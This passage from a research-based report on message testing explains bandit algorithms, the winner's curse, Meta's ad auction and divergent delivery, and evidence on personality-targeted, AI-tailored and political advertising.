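The two numbers in each bracket are one plus the clicks and one plus the sends without a click. For each new recipient, the software draws one click rate at random from each distribution and sends the variant with the higher draw. B's draw is higher about 92% of the time, which is the probability that B is better, so B gets about 92% of the next sends.

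A conventional significance test on the same 800 sends gives a p-value of about 0.15, so an analyst would normally call the result inconclusive and keep the shares equal. Thompson sampling instead shifts sends toward the message that is ahead, in proportion to the strength of the evidence. If the true click rates are 3% and 5%, the next 1,000 sends will produce about 48 clicks, compared with 40 under an even split.

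The drawback is that the software learns more slowly about the variant that fell behind. Suppose 920 of those 1,000 recipients get B and 41 click, while 80 get A and 3 click. The probability that B is better is then about 91%, slightly lower than before, because 80 more sends add little information about A. If A had just been unlucky at the start, the software might take a long time to find out. Changing the shares also complicates the final comparison. If B gets most of its sends at the weekend, when people click more, its overall click rate will look too good. A bandit is better for a sender who mainly wants clicks, while fixed shares are better for one who needs an accurate estimate of the difference.

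Bandits also start with no data, so they treat every variant as equally promising. Ye and colleagues reduce this *cold-start problem* with predictions from a language model. They trained the open model Llama 3 on past headline tests, and it picked the winner in 46.9% of new ones. Without such training, GPT-4 was right in 37.9%, and GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing. These models are old, but Dooskin's results show that more recent ones also do poorly on close comparisons.

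The trained model was too inaccurate to replace the test, but it gave the bandit a better start. The software treats each prediction as if it came from earlier sends, so a predicted click rate of 1% might count as 10 clicks from 1,000 imaginary views. The more reliable the model has been, the more imaginary views its prediction gets, but real views soon outnumber them. When Ye and colleagues replayed Upworthy's data with little traffic per test, this method brought 8 to 9% more clicks than an A/B test and 6 to 7% more than an ordinary bandit. With more traffic, its lead shrank to 4 to 5% over the A/B test and 2 to 3% over the bandit. The bandit in this comparison used a rule called upper confidence bound, which sends the variant with the highest optimistic estimate instead of drawing rates at random.

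### Why a thousand variants need millions of people

A short calculation shows how much the need for responses limits a sender who can easily produce variants. Suppose a campaign wants to raise support for a candidate. The true effects of its message variants average 0.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. These figures come from tests of American election ads, which a later section covers. The campaign tests each of K variants on n people and then uses the variant with the best result.

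The measured effect of each variant differs from its true effect by a random error. For a yes/no outcome on which people are about evenly split, the standard deviation of that error is

s = 50 / √n percentage points

The measured effects therefore spread more widely than the true ones, with a standard deviation of √(0.3² + s²). If M is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve, the winner's measured effect will on average be M × √(0.3² + s²) above that of the average variant. Only part of this lead is real. The real share is the variance of the true effects divided by the variance of the measured ones, or 0.3² / (0.3² + s²). Multiplying the lead by that share gives

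expected true gain = M × 0.3² / √(0.3² + s²)

M is about 1.54 for 10 variants, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so it rises slowly. But if the total number of people is fixed, each additional variant leaves fewer for the others, and s grows quickly. With 100,000 people in all, the results in percentage points are:

| Variants | People per variant | Error (s) | Winner's measured effect | Winner's true effect | True gain over the average variant |
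|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.04 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

Testing 1,000 variants gives a quarter of the gain from testing ten. The best number of variants to test on 100,000 people is about nine. The campaign would need ten million people to gain 0.5 points from testing 1,000 variants.

The table also shows the *winner's curse*, the tendency of a winner's measured effect to overstate its true effect. The winner of a large contest is likely to have been lucky as well as good. With 1,000 variants, the winner appears to raise support by 17 points, about twenty times its true effect. A naive campaign would believe that figure, and a consultant paid by results might not correct it. The remedy is to test the winner again on new people. If that is impossible, the analyst can multiply the winner's lead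 by the real share, which is 26% for ten variants and less than 0.4% for 1,000.

The calculation assumes that every variant gets the same number of people. A bandit would do somewhat better by dropping weak variants early, but after 100 people per variant, the error of 5 points is too large to reveal differences of 0.3 points. The calculation also assumes a control group, not counted among the 100,000, that is large enough for its own error not to matter. The 50 in the formula is the standard deviation, in percentage points, of an outcome with a 50% rate. For a click rate of 3% it would be 17, so Meta's 50 emails, which averaged about 100,000 recipients each, could be compared much more reliably. Finally, the calculation assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, which may be too wide for AI-written variants because they are so similar.

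Cheap variants are more useful if a model screens them before the test. Meta's reward model, described in the previous section, picked the better of two ads about 57% of the time. If its scores and the true effects both follow bell curves, the correlation between them is about 0.2. Suppose the campaign has an equally good model for its own messages, uses it to score 1,000 variants and tests only the top ten on 100,000 people. Those ten will be about 0.16 points better than the average variant. Picking the winner of the test then adds about 0.23 points, for a total gain of about 0.4. So even a weak predictor helps the campaign more than adding hundreds of variants to the test.

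But a campaign cannot assume that such a predictor is accurate, since the variant that the ranking model ranked highest in Meta's email test performed poorly. The campaign should first check its model against past tests, and include a few randomly chosen variants in the new test to see whether the model's highest-ranked variants do better.

### Matching messages to recipients

So far the software has looked for one winner. A *contextual bandit* can choose different variants for different people, because its predictions depend on facts about the recipient. Suppose a bookshop has one email offering a discount and another announcing new books, and knows whether each customer bought something in the past month. After some testing, its software estimates these click rates:

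discount email: 5% − 2 points if the customer bought recently
new-books email: 3% + 3 points if the customer bought recently

For a recent buyer, the predictions are 3% for the discount and 6% for the new books. For anybody else, they are 5% and 3%. If the software always sent the email with the higher prediction, it would never discover that its estimates were wrong. With Thompson sampling, it draws plausible values for all four numbers, works out the two predictions from those values and sends the email with the higher one. After the customer clicks or doesn't, the software updates the numbers for the email it sent. As the estimates become more certain, the draws vary less and each kind of customer nearly always gets the same email.

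Matching works only if a fact about the recipient changes the prediction for one message more than for the other. If recent buyers were 3 points more likely to click on either email, the software could predict who clicks most, but the discount email would still be the better choice for everyone. Many facts that predict behaviour well are therefore useless for matching. For example, a loyal customer may open every email, whatever its wording.

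Each fact about customers also adds to the numbers the software must estimate. With ten emails and 20 facts, it has 210 numbers to learn instead of ten. Differences between groups in their response to a message tend to be smaller than the response itself, so detecting them takes more people. Simulated audiences help little with this problem. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. The simulations reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the *interactions*, cases in which one factor changes the effect of another. A difference in how two groups respond to the same message is an interaction, so a model may help a sender find a good message but help little in deciding who should get which.

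Companies nevertheless sell software that chooses a version for each recipient. Klaviyo's *AI creative testing automation* describes a service that uses a subscriber's purchases and past behaviour to pick the version of a campaign, and sends it at the hour when that subscriber is most likely to respond. The company advises customers to send a control group the usual campaign and compare conversions and revenue, since open rates alone do not show whether the AI helped. This comparison is useful, but it measures the combined effect of the message and its timing. To find out how much choosing a version for each subscriber adds, a shop also needs a group that gets the version that performs best overall, still sent at each subscriber's best hour.

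### Learning about one person

A service that picks a winner for each subscriber can't do so by running a separate test on each one, because a single person gives far too few responses. Suppose Maria opens 20% of emails with a formal tone and 30% of those with a friendly one. By the usual formula, a sender would need about 290 emails of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take 11 years at one email a week. She can also read a given email for the first time only once, so the sender can learn which tone, argument or hour tends to work on her, but not which of two texts does.

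Software gets around the shortage by using data from similar people. Suppose readers like Maria open 20% of friendly emails. The more alike these readers are, the better their average predicts what she will do. Based on how much they vary, the software might give their average the same weight as 20 emails to Maria herself, four of them opened. If she then opens three of her first five friendly emails, her own rate is 60%, but the combined estimate is (4 + 3) / (20 + 5), or 28%. If she goes on to open 60 of 100, the estimate becomes 64 / 120, or 53%, because her own record counts for more as it grows. A service that works this way will choose messages for most people based mainly on their group, even if the choices appear personal.

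Software can also simulate Maria herself with a *digital twin*, a language model that plays one real person, with that person's answers to earlier questions in its prompt. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found an average correlation of only 0.20 between twins' answers and those of the people they simulated, which accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. In September 2026, Gupta reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that twins still did not replicate the views of their human counterparts. So even with a detailed profile, a sender cannot yet predict with much confidence how a particular person will respond to a message.

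Repeated contact helps software learn what works for each person when people respond often and differ a lot. If Maria opens 10% of morning emails and 40% of evening ones, about 29 of each, or two months of daily emails, are enough to detect the difference. An app that sends several notifications a day could detect it in weeks, and a chatbot may get dozens of replies in one evening. But frequent contact also changes how people respond, because they tire of messages. What worked on Maria in March may annoy her in May, so the software has to give more weight to recent responses and loses part of what it learned from older ones.

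The four-week exercise study mentioned in the first section shows how hard it is to get a benefit from this kind of learning. Hofer and colleagues recruited participants at a university, and 54 took part. Each day, they answered questions about their motivation and wrote a few lines about the day. An app then randomly picked one of five systems to send them a message and asked them to rate how helpful the message was, from 1 to 5. Each message used one of four techniques: keeping track of activity, stressing the benefits of exercise, stressing the costs of inactivity, or comparing the person with others. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical details and the results for 941 rated messages.

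| System | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Random technique, fixed text | 2.62 |
| Bandit picks the technique, fixed text | 2.76 |
| Language model picks the technique and writes the text | 3.79 |
| The same, with the person's recent messages and ratings in the prompt | 3.89 |
| Bandit picks the technique, language model writes the text | 3.79 |

The language model added about one point, and adding the bandit made no measurable difference. In interviews, participants said they valued messages that responded to what they had written that day, which the fixed texts could not do. One complained of writing a whole message "for like nothing". The fixed texts were also much shorter, so length as well as relevance may have affected the ratings.

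The bandit may have had little to improve because GPT-4 Turbo, choosing on its own, already stressed the benefits of exercise 60 to 70% of the time, and participants rated that technique highest. According to Song and colleagues, choosing with the bandit had other advantages, as it needed shorter prompts, followed a rule that a researcher can inspect, and used all four techniques more evenly, which some participants liked.

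The study cannot rule out a modest gain. After adjustment for mood, stress and other differences, messages from the combined system scored 0.20 points higher than those from the language model alone (95% confidence interval about −0.05 to 0.45). The one attempt to learn about individuals, which put a person's own history in the prompt, gave an adjusted gain of 0.08 points, which could also be chance. Each person rated about 17 messages on average, or three or four from each system, so there was little data on any individual to learn from. The researchers had expected this, and the two systems with a bandit each used a single bandit for all participants, which learned from fewer than 200 ratings. Most participants were students, and the study ran into their final exams.

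The bandit's design was a more basic limit. Its inputs included each person's confidence, openness to social influence, and focus on gains or losses. But in the formula that Song and colleagues give, each of these inputs has the same weight for every technique. They raise or lower all four predictions together, as in the bookshop whose recent buyers click more on everything, and cannot change which technique has the highest prediction. The bandit could therefore search for the best technique for the whole group but not match techniques to people.

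## How advertising platforms decide who sees each version

A sender with an email list chooses which variant goes to each address. An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram supplies the variants, a budget and a description of the audience, but the platform picks the individuals who see each variant. The platform runs its own adaptive selection on top of the advertiser's, using far more data about the recipients than the advertiser has.

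### The ad auction

Each time there is room for an ad in someone's feed, Meta holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that person. The highest bidder does not always win. As Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Meta also predicts how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click or buy, and judges the ad's quality from its content and users' past feedback. In simplified form:

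value of the ad = bid × predicted chance of the response + quality score

The ad with the highest value in the auction appears. That value depends partly on a prediction of how the user will respond, which varies with the person as well as the ad. Meta's software summarizes each user in 72 numbers, calculated from facts such as which pages the user has liked and how many ads the user has clicked. New responses improve the predictions for later auctions, much as they do in a contextual bandit.

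Suppose a shoe shop bids €1 per click on two ads, one about speed and one about comfort. If we ignore quality scores, an ad with a 4% chance of a click is worth 4 cents each time it is shown.

| | Runners | Walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed ad | 4% click, worth 4 cents | 1% click, worth 1 cent |
| Comfort ad | 5% click, worth 5 cents | 2% click, worth 2 cents |
| Best rival ad | worth 3 cents | worth 1.5 cents |

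The comfort ad has a higher click rate than the speed ad among both runners and walkers, and it wins the auctions for both groups. The speed ad wins only the auctions for runners. If there are equal numbers of runners and walkers, the overall click rate will be 4% for the speed ad and 3.5% for the comfort ad, so a shop that compares overall click rates will pick the worse ad.

This is *divergent delivery*, in which a platform shows two variants to different kinds of people, so their results cannot be compared fairly. Braun and Schwartz (2024) trace the term to the marketing researcher Garrett Johnson. Meta's A/B tests assign people to variants at random, but this does not prevent divergent delivery, because the assigned variant must still win an auction to appear. In the example, walkers assigned to the speed ad never see it.

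### Meta's plan to automate the whole ad

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta wanted to take over the rest of the advertising process. According to Social Media Today, an advertiser would supply a product image and a budget, and AI would produce the pictures, video and text, choose the audience and suggest how much to spend. Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026* gives the end of 2026 as the target and adds that advertisers could supply a web address instead of the image. Meta's tools could already write variations of an ad, alter videos and design backgrounds, according to Madhyamam Online's *Meta eyes fully automated AI advertising by 2026, pushing industry disruption*.

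Much of Meta's plan to automate advertising is now in place. EMARKETER's *Meta expands AI business assistant to all advertisers* describes Advantage+, Meta's suite of automated advertising tools, as able to run a sales campaign from start to finish. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Meta to retire Automated Ads, shifts focus fully to Advantage+ campaigns* reports that Meta is also retiring an older product that built ads from a short questionnaire. A newer feature writes separate ads for different types of buyer, such as bargain hunters and people who care about style, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied. But in 2026 the agency still described a campaign that needs only a web address and a budget as something Meta was working towards, and it is unclear whether Meta now offers one.

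Advertisers have lost some control over who sees their ads. Under one Advantage+ setting, Meta treats the ages and interests an advertiser enters as suggestions, as El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) note in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*. Full automation could also mean that advertisers no longer check the text, because someone who supplies only a picture and a budget may never look at the variants.

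### The dispute over personality targeting

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known field evidence for matching messages to personality. Facebook did not let advertisers target introverts or extraverts directly, so the researchers targeted people by their "Likes", the pages and topics they had marked as interesting. In a database of Likes and personality questionnaires, fans of "Stargate" tended to be introverted and fans of "Making People Laugh" extraverted. The researchers then ran ads for a British beauty retailer, some written for introverts and some for extraverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences. The campaign reached 3.1 million women, of whom 390 bought something. The table gives purchases per 100,000 women reached.

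| Audience | Ads for introverts | Ads for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts | 11.4 | 14.4 |

Women who saw ads that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those who saw mismatched ones. That is about 15 purchases per 100,000 women instead of 10.

Comparing matched ads with mismatched ones overstates the benefit of matching, because a sensible advertiser wouldn't deliberately send people the wrong ad. The realistic alternative is to send everyone the ads that do best overall. Here those were the introvert ads, which would have brought about 13.6 purchases per 100,000 women. Matching improved on that by only about 11%. All of that gain came from the extraverts, and it is small enough that it could be due to chance.

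A second campaign, for a crossword app, matched ads to people's openness, a preference for novelty over convention. Matched ads brought 1.31 times as many installations per person reached as mismatched ads. But the ad written for conventional people did at least as well as the other ad with both audiences, so the advertiser could have shown it to everyone without losing installations. Among conventional people, 0.96% installed the app after seeing that ad, compared with 0.41% for the ad written for open-minded people. Among open-minded people, the figures were 0.53% and 0.48%.

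In a third campaign, for a puzzle game, the researchers compared the company's usual "Ready? FIRE!" ad with a calmer one about unwinding after a hard day. The audience was fans of similar games, who tended to be introverted. The calmer ad brought 15% more installations per person reached. It may have been more appealing to people in general, but a further analysis by Matz and colleagues suggests that this doesn't fully explain the result.

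In a 2018 letter to the journal that had published the study, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection, that Facebook's software had chosen who saw each ad instead of assigning people at random. The extraverts who saw the extravert ads may therefore have differed from the extraverts who saw the introvert ads, perhaps in how ready they were to buy cosmetics. Matz and her colleagues replied in the journal that Facebook's optimization was highly unlikely to explain the effects. Their original analysis had adjusted for age in the first campaign, and for age and gender in the second, and the results held.

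The reply is partly convincing, because the software could have created a false matching effect only by finding readier buyers for the matched ads than for the mismatched ones. But that could have happened, since the software predicts responses partly from an ad's content, and age and gender are a small part of the data it has on people. Delivery was also clearly uneven in the crossword campaign, where the matched ad reached 18,210 conventional people and the mismatched ad reached 8,926. Random assignment to equal groups would not produce that difference.

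Burtch and colleagues have since measured how common the problem is. Gordon, one of the three critics, is a co-author, and the other authors all work for Meta at least part-time. The team compared A/B tests with Meta's *lift tests*, which have a control group. In a lift test, when the advertiser's ad wins an auction for someone in the control group, Meta removes it and shows the next best ad. Both groups go through the same selection, so they should be alike.

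For every test, the researchers checked 86 facts about the people in each group, including age, gender, number of friends and the 72 numbers that Meta uses for ranking ads. If two groups differ only by chance, about 5% of these checks will give a statistically significant difference.

| Tests | Number of tests | Significant differences | Differences above 0.2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
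| Lift tests | 3,204 | 5% | 0.16% |
| All A/B tests | 181,890 | 25% | 22% |
| A/B tests with matching settings, aimed at conversions such as purchases | not given | 32% | 14.4% |
| A/B tests with matching settings, aimed at awareness | 612 | 18% | 5.07% |

Even when both variants had the same goal, target audience, budget and bidding, the people who saw them often differed. The audiences differed most when the advertiser wanted purchases, because Meta's software then looks for people likely to buy after seeing each variant. When the advertiser wants awareness, the software aims to reach as many people as possible, so it is less selective.

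Burtch and colleagues argue that divergent delivery is not a fault, because an advertiser choosing a variant to run on Meta wants to know how each will do when Meta delivers it, and the A/B test measures exactly that. This is a good defense of using the test to choose Meta ads, but it does not apply to a study of whether introverts and extraverts respond to different messages, or to a sender who wants to reuse the winning text in a letter or on another platform.

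A sender can reduce the problem by choosing reach as the ads' only goal on Meta, selecting placements manually, giving every variant identical settings and showing each person the ad about once. In three tests of single-image ads that met nearly all of these conditions, Burtch and colleagues found no sign of imbalance between the variants' audiences. They found little in 17 older ones or in a purpose-built test with more than 1.8 million ad views, but they warn that no settings guarantee balance. Such single-image tests were rare (three among 181,890), which suggests that few advertisers use Meta's tool to learn which message persuades the same people more.

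### A live test of ads tailored by AI

Matz and colleagues' ads were the work of people. El Fraihi and colleagues tested whether AI could tailor ads to men, women, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 or over. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write Facebook ads for 20 Guardian articles. Each model used three kinds of tailoring:

- *Linguistic* tailoring changed the tone or addressed the group by name.
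- *Conceptual* tailoring added themes associated with the group that were not in the article.
- *Contextual* tailoring stressed the parts of the article most likely to appeal to the group.

The models wrote 780 ads, including 60 generic ones. GPT-4o scored them for persuasiveness, relevance and faithfulness to the article, and the researchers picked the best ads for one article, about hiking the GR20 trail in Corsica. They then ran four A/B tests on Meta's platforms in the United Kingdom, one for each group. Each test compared the three tailored ads with a generic text and with the same image alone. The table shows the share of people reached who liked, shared, saved, commented on or otherwise interacted with the ad.

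| Audience | Image only | Generic | Linguistic | Conceptual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 21% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18–24 | 24% | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Aged 55+ | 13% | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

Tailoring did not reliably raise engagement. Across the four groups, about 22.0% of people engaged with the tailored ads and 20.6% with the generic one, a difference that could be due to chance. In their statistical model, the researchers compared each style with the image alone, not with the generic text, and found no average gain from any of the three. Linguistic tailoring worked significantly worse with older adults than with young ones. Among older adults, 14% engaged with the linguistically tailored ad and 19% with the generic text.

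The ad began "Fellow adventurers (55+)", and addressing people by age may have put them off. But GPT-4o had also given this ad the lowest score of the 13 texts in the live tests. The study used only one text for each style and group, so the effect of a style can't be separated from the effect of a weak ad.

The tests were small. Each variant had a budget of €60 and reached between 482 and 816 people. With about 600 people per variant and engagement near 20%, a difference must be at least 6 or 7 percentage points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An improvement the size of AdLlama's, 6.7% relative, would raise engagement by little more than 1 point, and a test this small would almost certainly miss it. El Fraihi and colleagues acknowledge that the differences that did appear may come partly from the audiences, because Meta's software also chose who saw each ad.

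To learn what people thought of the ads when Meta wasn't choosing who saw them, the researchers surveyed 800 people, 200 from each group, and got different results from the live test. Men, women and young adults most often picked the generic ad as the most appealing (42%, 42% and 37%), but in the live test it had the lowest engagement rate of the five ads with women and young adults. Older adults preferred conceptual tailoring for themselves. When asked what would appeal to people like them, they most often chose the linguistic ad, which had done worst of the four texts with their age group.

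The clearest effect was on who saw the ads. In a separate experiment, El Fraihi and colleagues let Meta's software show the ads to anyone in the United Kingdom, with no other targeting. They ran 30 copies of each ad at once to average out random variation. With the image alone, a median of 62.7% of the people reached were men. Adding the linguistic text for women lowered that share by about 8 percentage points, to 54.4%. The other two texts for women lowered it by about 4 points. Contextual text for young adults raised their share from 40.9% to 49.1%.

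The linguistic and conceptual ads written for older adults reduced their share of the audience to about 8%, from 14.1% for the image alone. The contextual ad made no clear difference. El Fraihi and colleagues suggest that Meta's software did not associate the article with older people, and that the added wording narrowed the audience further instead of correcting this.

These results come from one article and one image, so the size of the shifts may differ for other products. They still show that wording can act as targeting. A sender who selects no audience can reach more women by writing "Women, escape the everyday!", and a sender who writes for older people may reach fewer of them.

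### From a view to a changed belief

Both the sender and the platform learn from whatever responses they record. The more closely a type of response reflects persuasion, the rarer or harder to measure it is.

| Signal | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| View | The ad appeared on the person's screen | Whether the person read it |
| Click | The person was curious, or touched the screen by accident | Whether the person believed or wanted anything |
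| Reply | The person cared enough to react | Whether the reaction was approval or anger |
| Purchase | The person acted | Whether the person would have bought anyway |
| Changed belief | People who saw the message answer questions differently from a control group | Whether those who answered are typical, and whether the change lasts |

In the beauty campaign, about one woman in 300 clicked and one in 8,000 bought something. The click rate was 0.33% whether or not the ads matched the women's personalities, but matched ads led to more purchases. Of the four combinations of ad and audience, extravert ads shown to introverts had the highest click rate and the lowest purchase rate, so software that optimized for clicks would have favored that combination.

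At the beauty campaign's rates, detecting a 10% relative improvement would require about 500,000 people per variant for clicks and about 13 million for purchases. Burtch and colleagues found that asking Meta to optimize for purchases also makes the variants' audiences less alike, so a sender who switches from clicks to purchases gets a more useful signal but a less fair comparison.

Meta's A/B tests have no control group, so the purchases they link to an ad include some that customers would have made anyway. Lift tests avoid this by adding a control group and counting every purchase in both groups. They show how many purchases an ad added among the people Meta chose for it, but not which of two ads would do better with the same people.

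A scam advertiser's goal is payment, but a campaign meant to change minds has to ask people what they think. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* describes an attempt to do this on Meta using video ads followed by short polls in people's feeds. The researchers could not control who saw the ads, watched the videos or answered the polls, and Meta gave them only totals, not individual answers. Respondents in the treatment and control groups were similar in gender but less so in age. The videos may also have made people who already held accurate beliefs more willing to answer, which would look the same in the totals as people changing their minds.

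## What testing and targeting add to election advertising

The ballot is secret, so election campaigns can't see how each person voted, which is the response they care about most. Researchers instead study the effects of political ads in two ways, which give rather different results. In a *field experiment*, a campaign contacts randomly chosen voters in its usual way, and researchers later survey both these voters and those who weren't contacted, or check public records, which list who voted but not for whom. In a *survey experiment*, people watch an ad as part of a questionnaire and then answer questions about the candidates.

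### What ordinary campaigning achieves

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) concludes that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections is zero. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own, in which real campaigns chose at random whom to contact. The average effect was zero in both sets. They found persuasion in only two rare situations. One was when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing side invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. The other was when a campaign contacted people long before election day and measured the effect immediately, but that effect faded.

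Survey experiments find slightly larger effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, some participants watched campaign ads and others watched a car insurance ad. Across 59 experiments, the campaign ads moved opinions of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for attack and promotional ads. Chance could explain the differences between ads, but experiments with 1,000 or 2,000 people are too small to show that one ad is half a percentage point better than another.

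The largest trial covered an entire digital campaign. In 2020 Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues compared turnout among 1.7 million voters the campaign targeted with turnout among 288,000 voters it left out at random. Statistical models had marked voters in both groups as persuadable. The campaign delivered an average of 754 ad views to each targeted voter.

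The ads had no detectable effect on average turnout (−0.06 points, 95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.17). But turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference of 0.7 points is just large enough to distinguish from chance. If all these people voted the way they leaned, the ads improved Biden's margin by about 3,000 votes across five states, at nearly $3,000 per vote. The ads' main purpose was to get people to switch candidates, but the trial could not detect whether they did.

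This trial shows that an average can hide opposite effects on different groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, published in January 2026, argues that research has neglected such effects, and concludes that ads meant to discourage voting probably reduced turnout among the people they targeted in 2016. According to PsyPost, participants installed software that recorded every political ad in their social media feeds in the six weeks before the election. This evidence is weaker than a randomized trial because the advertisers and the platform chose who saw the ads, and may have chosen people who were already less likely to vote.

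Text messages have a small effect on turnout. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) reports that texts raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 percentage points, compared with a control group that got none. At that rate, a campaign that texts 100,000 supporters gets 250 more of them to vote.

### How much ads differ

Kalla and Broockman's collection included only one published field experiment on candidates' television ads, and it was too small to compare one ad with another. Campaigns' own tests make that comparison possible. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analyzed 146 survey experiments that 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests ads. More than 500,000 people took part. Each watched either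 one of 617 campaign videos or a public service video on a subject such as texting while driving, and most then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers had every test that met their criteria, so campaigns could not withhold unfavorable results.

Even if all 617 ads were equally persuasive, their measured effects would differ by chance. With so many ads, the researchers could estimate how much variation chance would produce and treat the rest as real differences between ads. The table shows the results for voting intention in percentage points, with the true spread given as a standard deviation.

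| Elections | People per ad | Average effect | True spread | 95% interval for the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below president | 479 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| 2020, below president | 348 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.9 |
| 2020, president | 717 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

Hewitt and colleagues estimate that, across all their measures, the standard deviation of ads' persuasive effects is about half the average effect, so an ad one standard deviation above average persuades about 50% more people than an average ad. For voting intention in 2020, the ratio was closer to 0.4. The absolute differences are tiny, especially in the presidential race, where most people had already made up their minds about the candidates.

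Predicting which ads would do better proved very hard. Political scientists and consultants have many theories, such as that attacks work better than praise, or that ordinary people are more convincing than politicians. Student assistants rated the videos on these and other features, and the researchers checked whether each feature went with larger effects. Features that predicted success in 2018 failed to do so in 2020. Only one of 39 comparisons showed a significant effect in the same direction in every set of elections where the researchers had measured the feature. In that comparison, pushier ads made people like the candidate more in both 2020 sets, but they did not have a consistent effect on voting intention. One success in 39 could easily be luck, and the raters often disagreed about how pushy an ad was.

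The main theories together explained at most about a third of the variation in effects, and in some cases none of it. The ads differed in many ways at once, so a theory could be right about the effect of tone and still be useless for choosing between two finished ads. So a campaign that has an AI model write variants in five tones has no good reason to expect any particular tone to work best. Hewitt's thesis, *What's at stake in political messaging?*, extends the finding to policy issues and reports mixed results from rewording messages to suit the values of particular groups.

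### Why testing favours campaigns with money

If nobody can recognize the best ad by watching it, a campaign has to pay to find it. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical Senate campaign to see how much it should spend. They assumed that making an ad costs $15,000 and that each test participant costs $2.50. They also assumed that gaining one vote takes $200 of television advertising, an estimate from earlier research by Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw. That estimate already accounts for ads having less effect on television than in a survey.

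For each budget between $500,000 and $5 million, the researchers tried many combinations of how many ads to make and how many people to test them on. They simulated 10,000 tests of each combination. In each simulation, the campaign spent the rest of its money airing the ad that tested best, which wasn't always the most persuasive one. The combination that won the most votes spent 10 to 13% of the budget on making and testing ads. If all ads were almost equally persuasive, it would be best to spend nothing on tests. If the spread in persuasiveness were as large as the average effect, the best share would be 13 to 17%.

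| Media budget | Votes won without testing | Extra votes from testing | Cost per vote with testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 1,581 | $152 |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 15,197 | $124 |

Without testing, the richer campaign wins five times as many votes as the poorer one. With testing, it wins six times as many, because it gains nearly ten times as much from testing as the poorer campaign does. A test costs the same whether the winning ad will reach ten thousand people or ten million, but its value grows with the audience. The richer campaign can also afford to make more ads and test them on more people. Testing therefore increases the advantage of having more money, which Hewitt and colleagues regard as a troubling implication for democracy.

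The real multiplier is probably smaller, partly because campaigns have run much smaller tests than the simulation recommends. At the simulation's prices, $600,000, or 12% of a $5 million budget, would pay for 20 ads and 120,000 participants, or 6,000 per ad. The presidential tests in the archive averaged 717. By the formula in the section on choosing messages, a sample of that size has a random error of about 1.9 points, six times the true spread. Adjusting for facts such as party membership reduces the error, but probably not enough to pick the best ad reliably.

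In the simulation, only one side tests its ads. When both sides test, part of the gain cancels out, although the side with more money keeps an advantage. This matters because testing has become common. Swayable alone tested ads for Democrats in 20 of the 36 closest House races in 2022, up from 6 of 30 in 2018. A party could also pay for tests and share the results with candidates who have less money, but the archive suggests that what works changes from one race to the next, which would make the shared results less useful.

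Four of the eight researchers have a financial interest in Swayable, which sells the kind of service that the simulation's results support buying. But the company had agreed to let them publish whatever they found.

Cheap AI-made ads would only partly change this calculation. Half of the $600,000 in the example goes to making the ads, and avoiding that cost would help a poorer campaign. But participants would still cost $2.50 each, and the value of a good ad would still depend on how much airtime the campaign could buy.

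### What targeting adds to testing

A campaign that has tested its ads can show everyone the ad that performed best, or use the same data to show different people different ads. Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues compared these strategies in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). MIT News describes their method in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. The researchers made video ads for two campaigns. One supported the U.S. Citizenship Act, President Biden's immigration reform, and the other was about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. More than 23,000 people either watched one randomly chosen video or got only basic information about the policy, and then gave their opinion of it.

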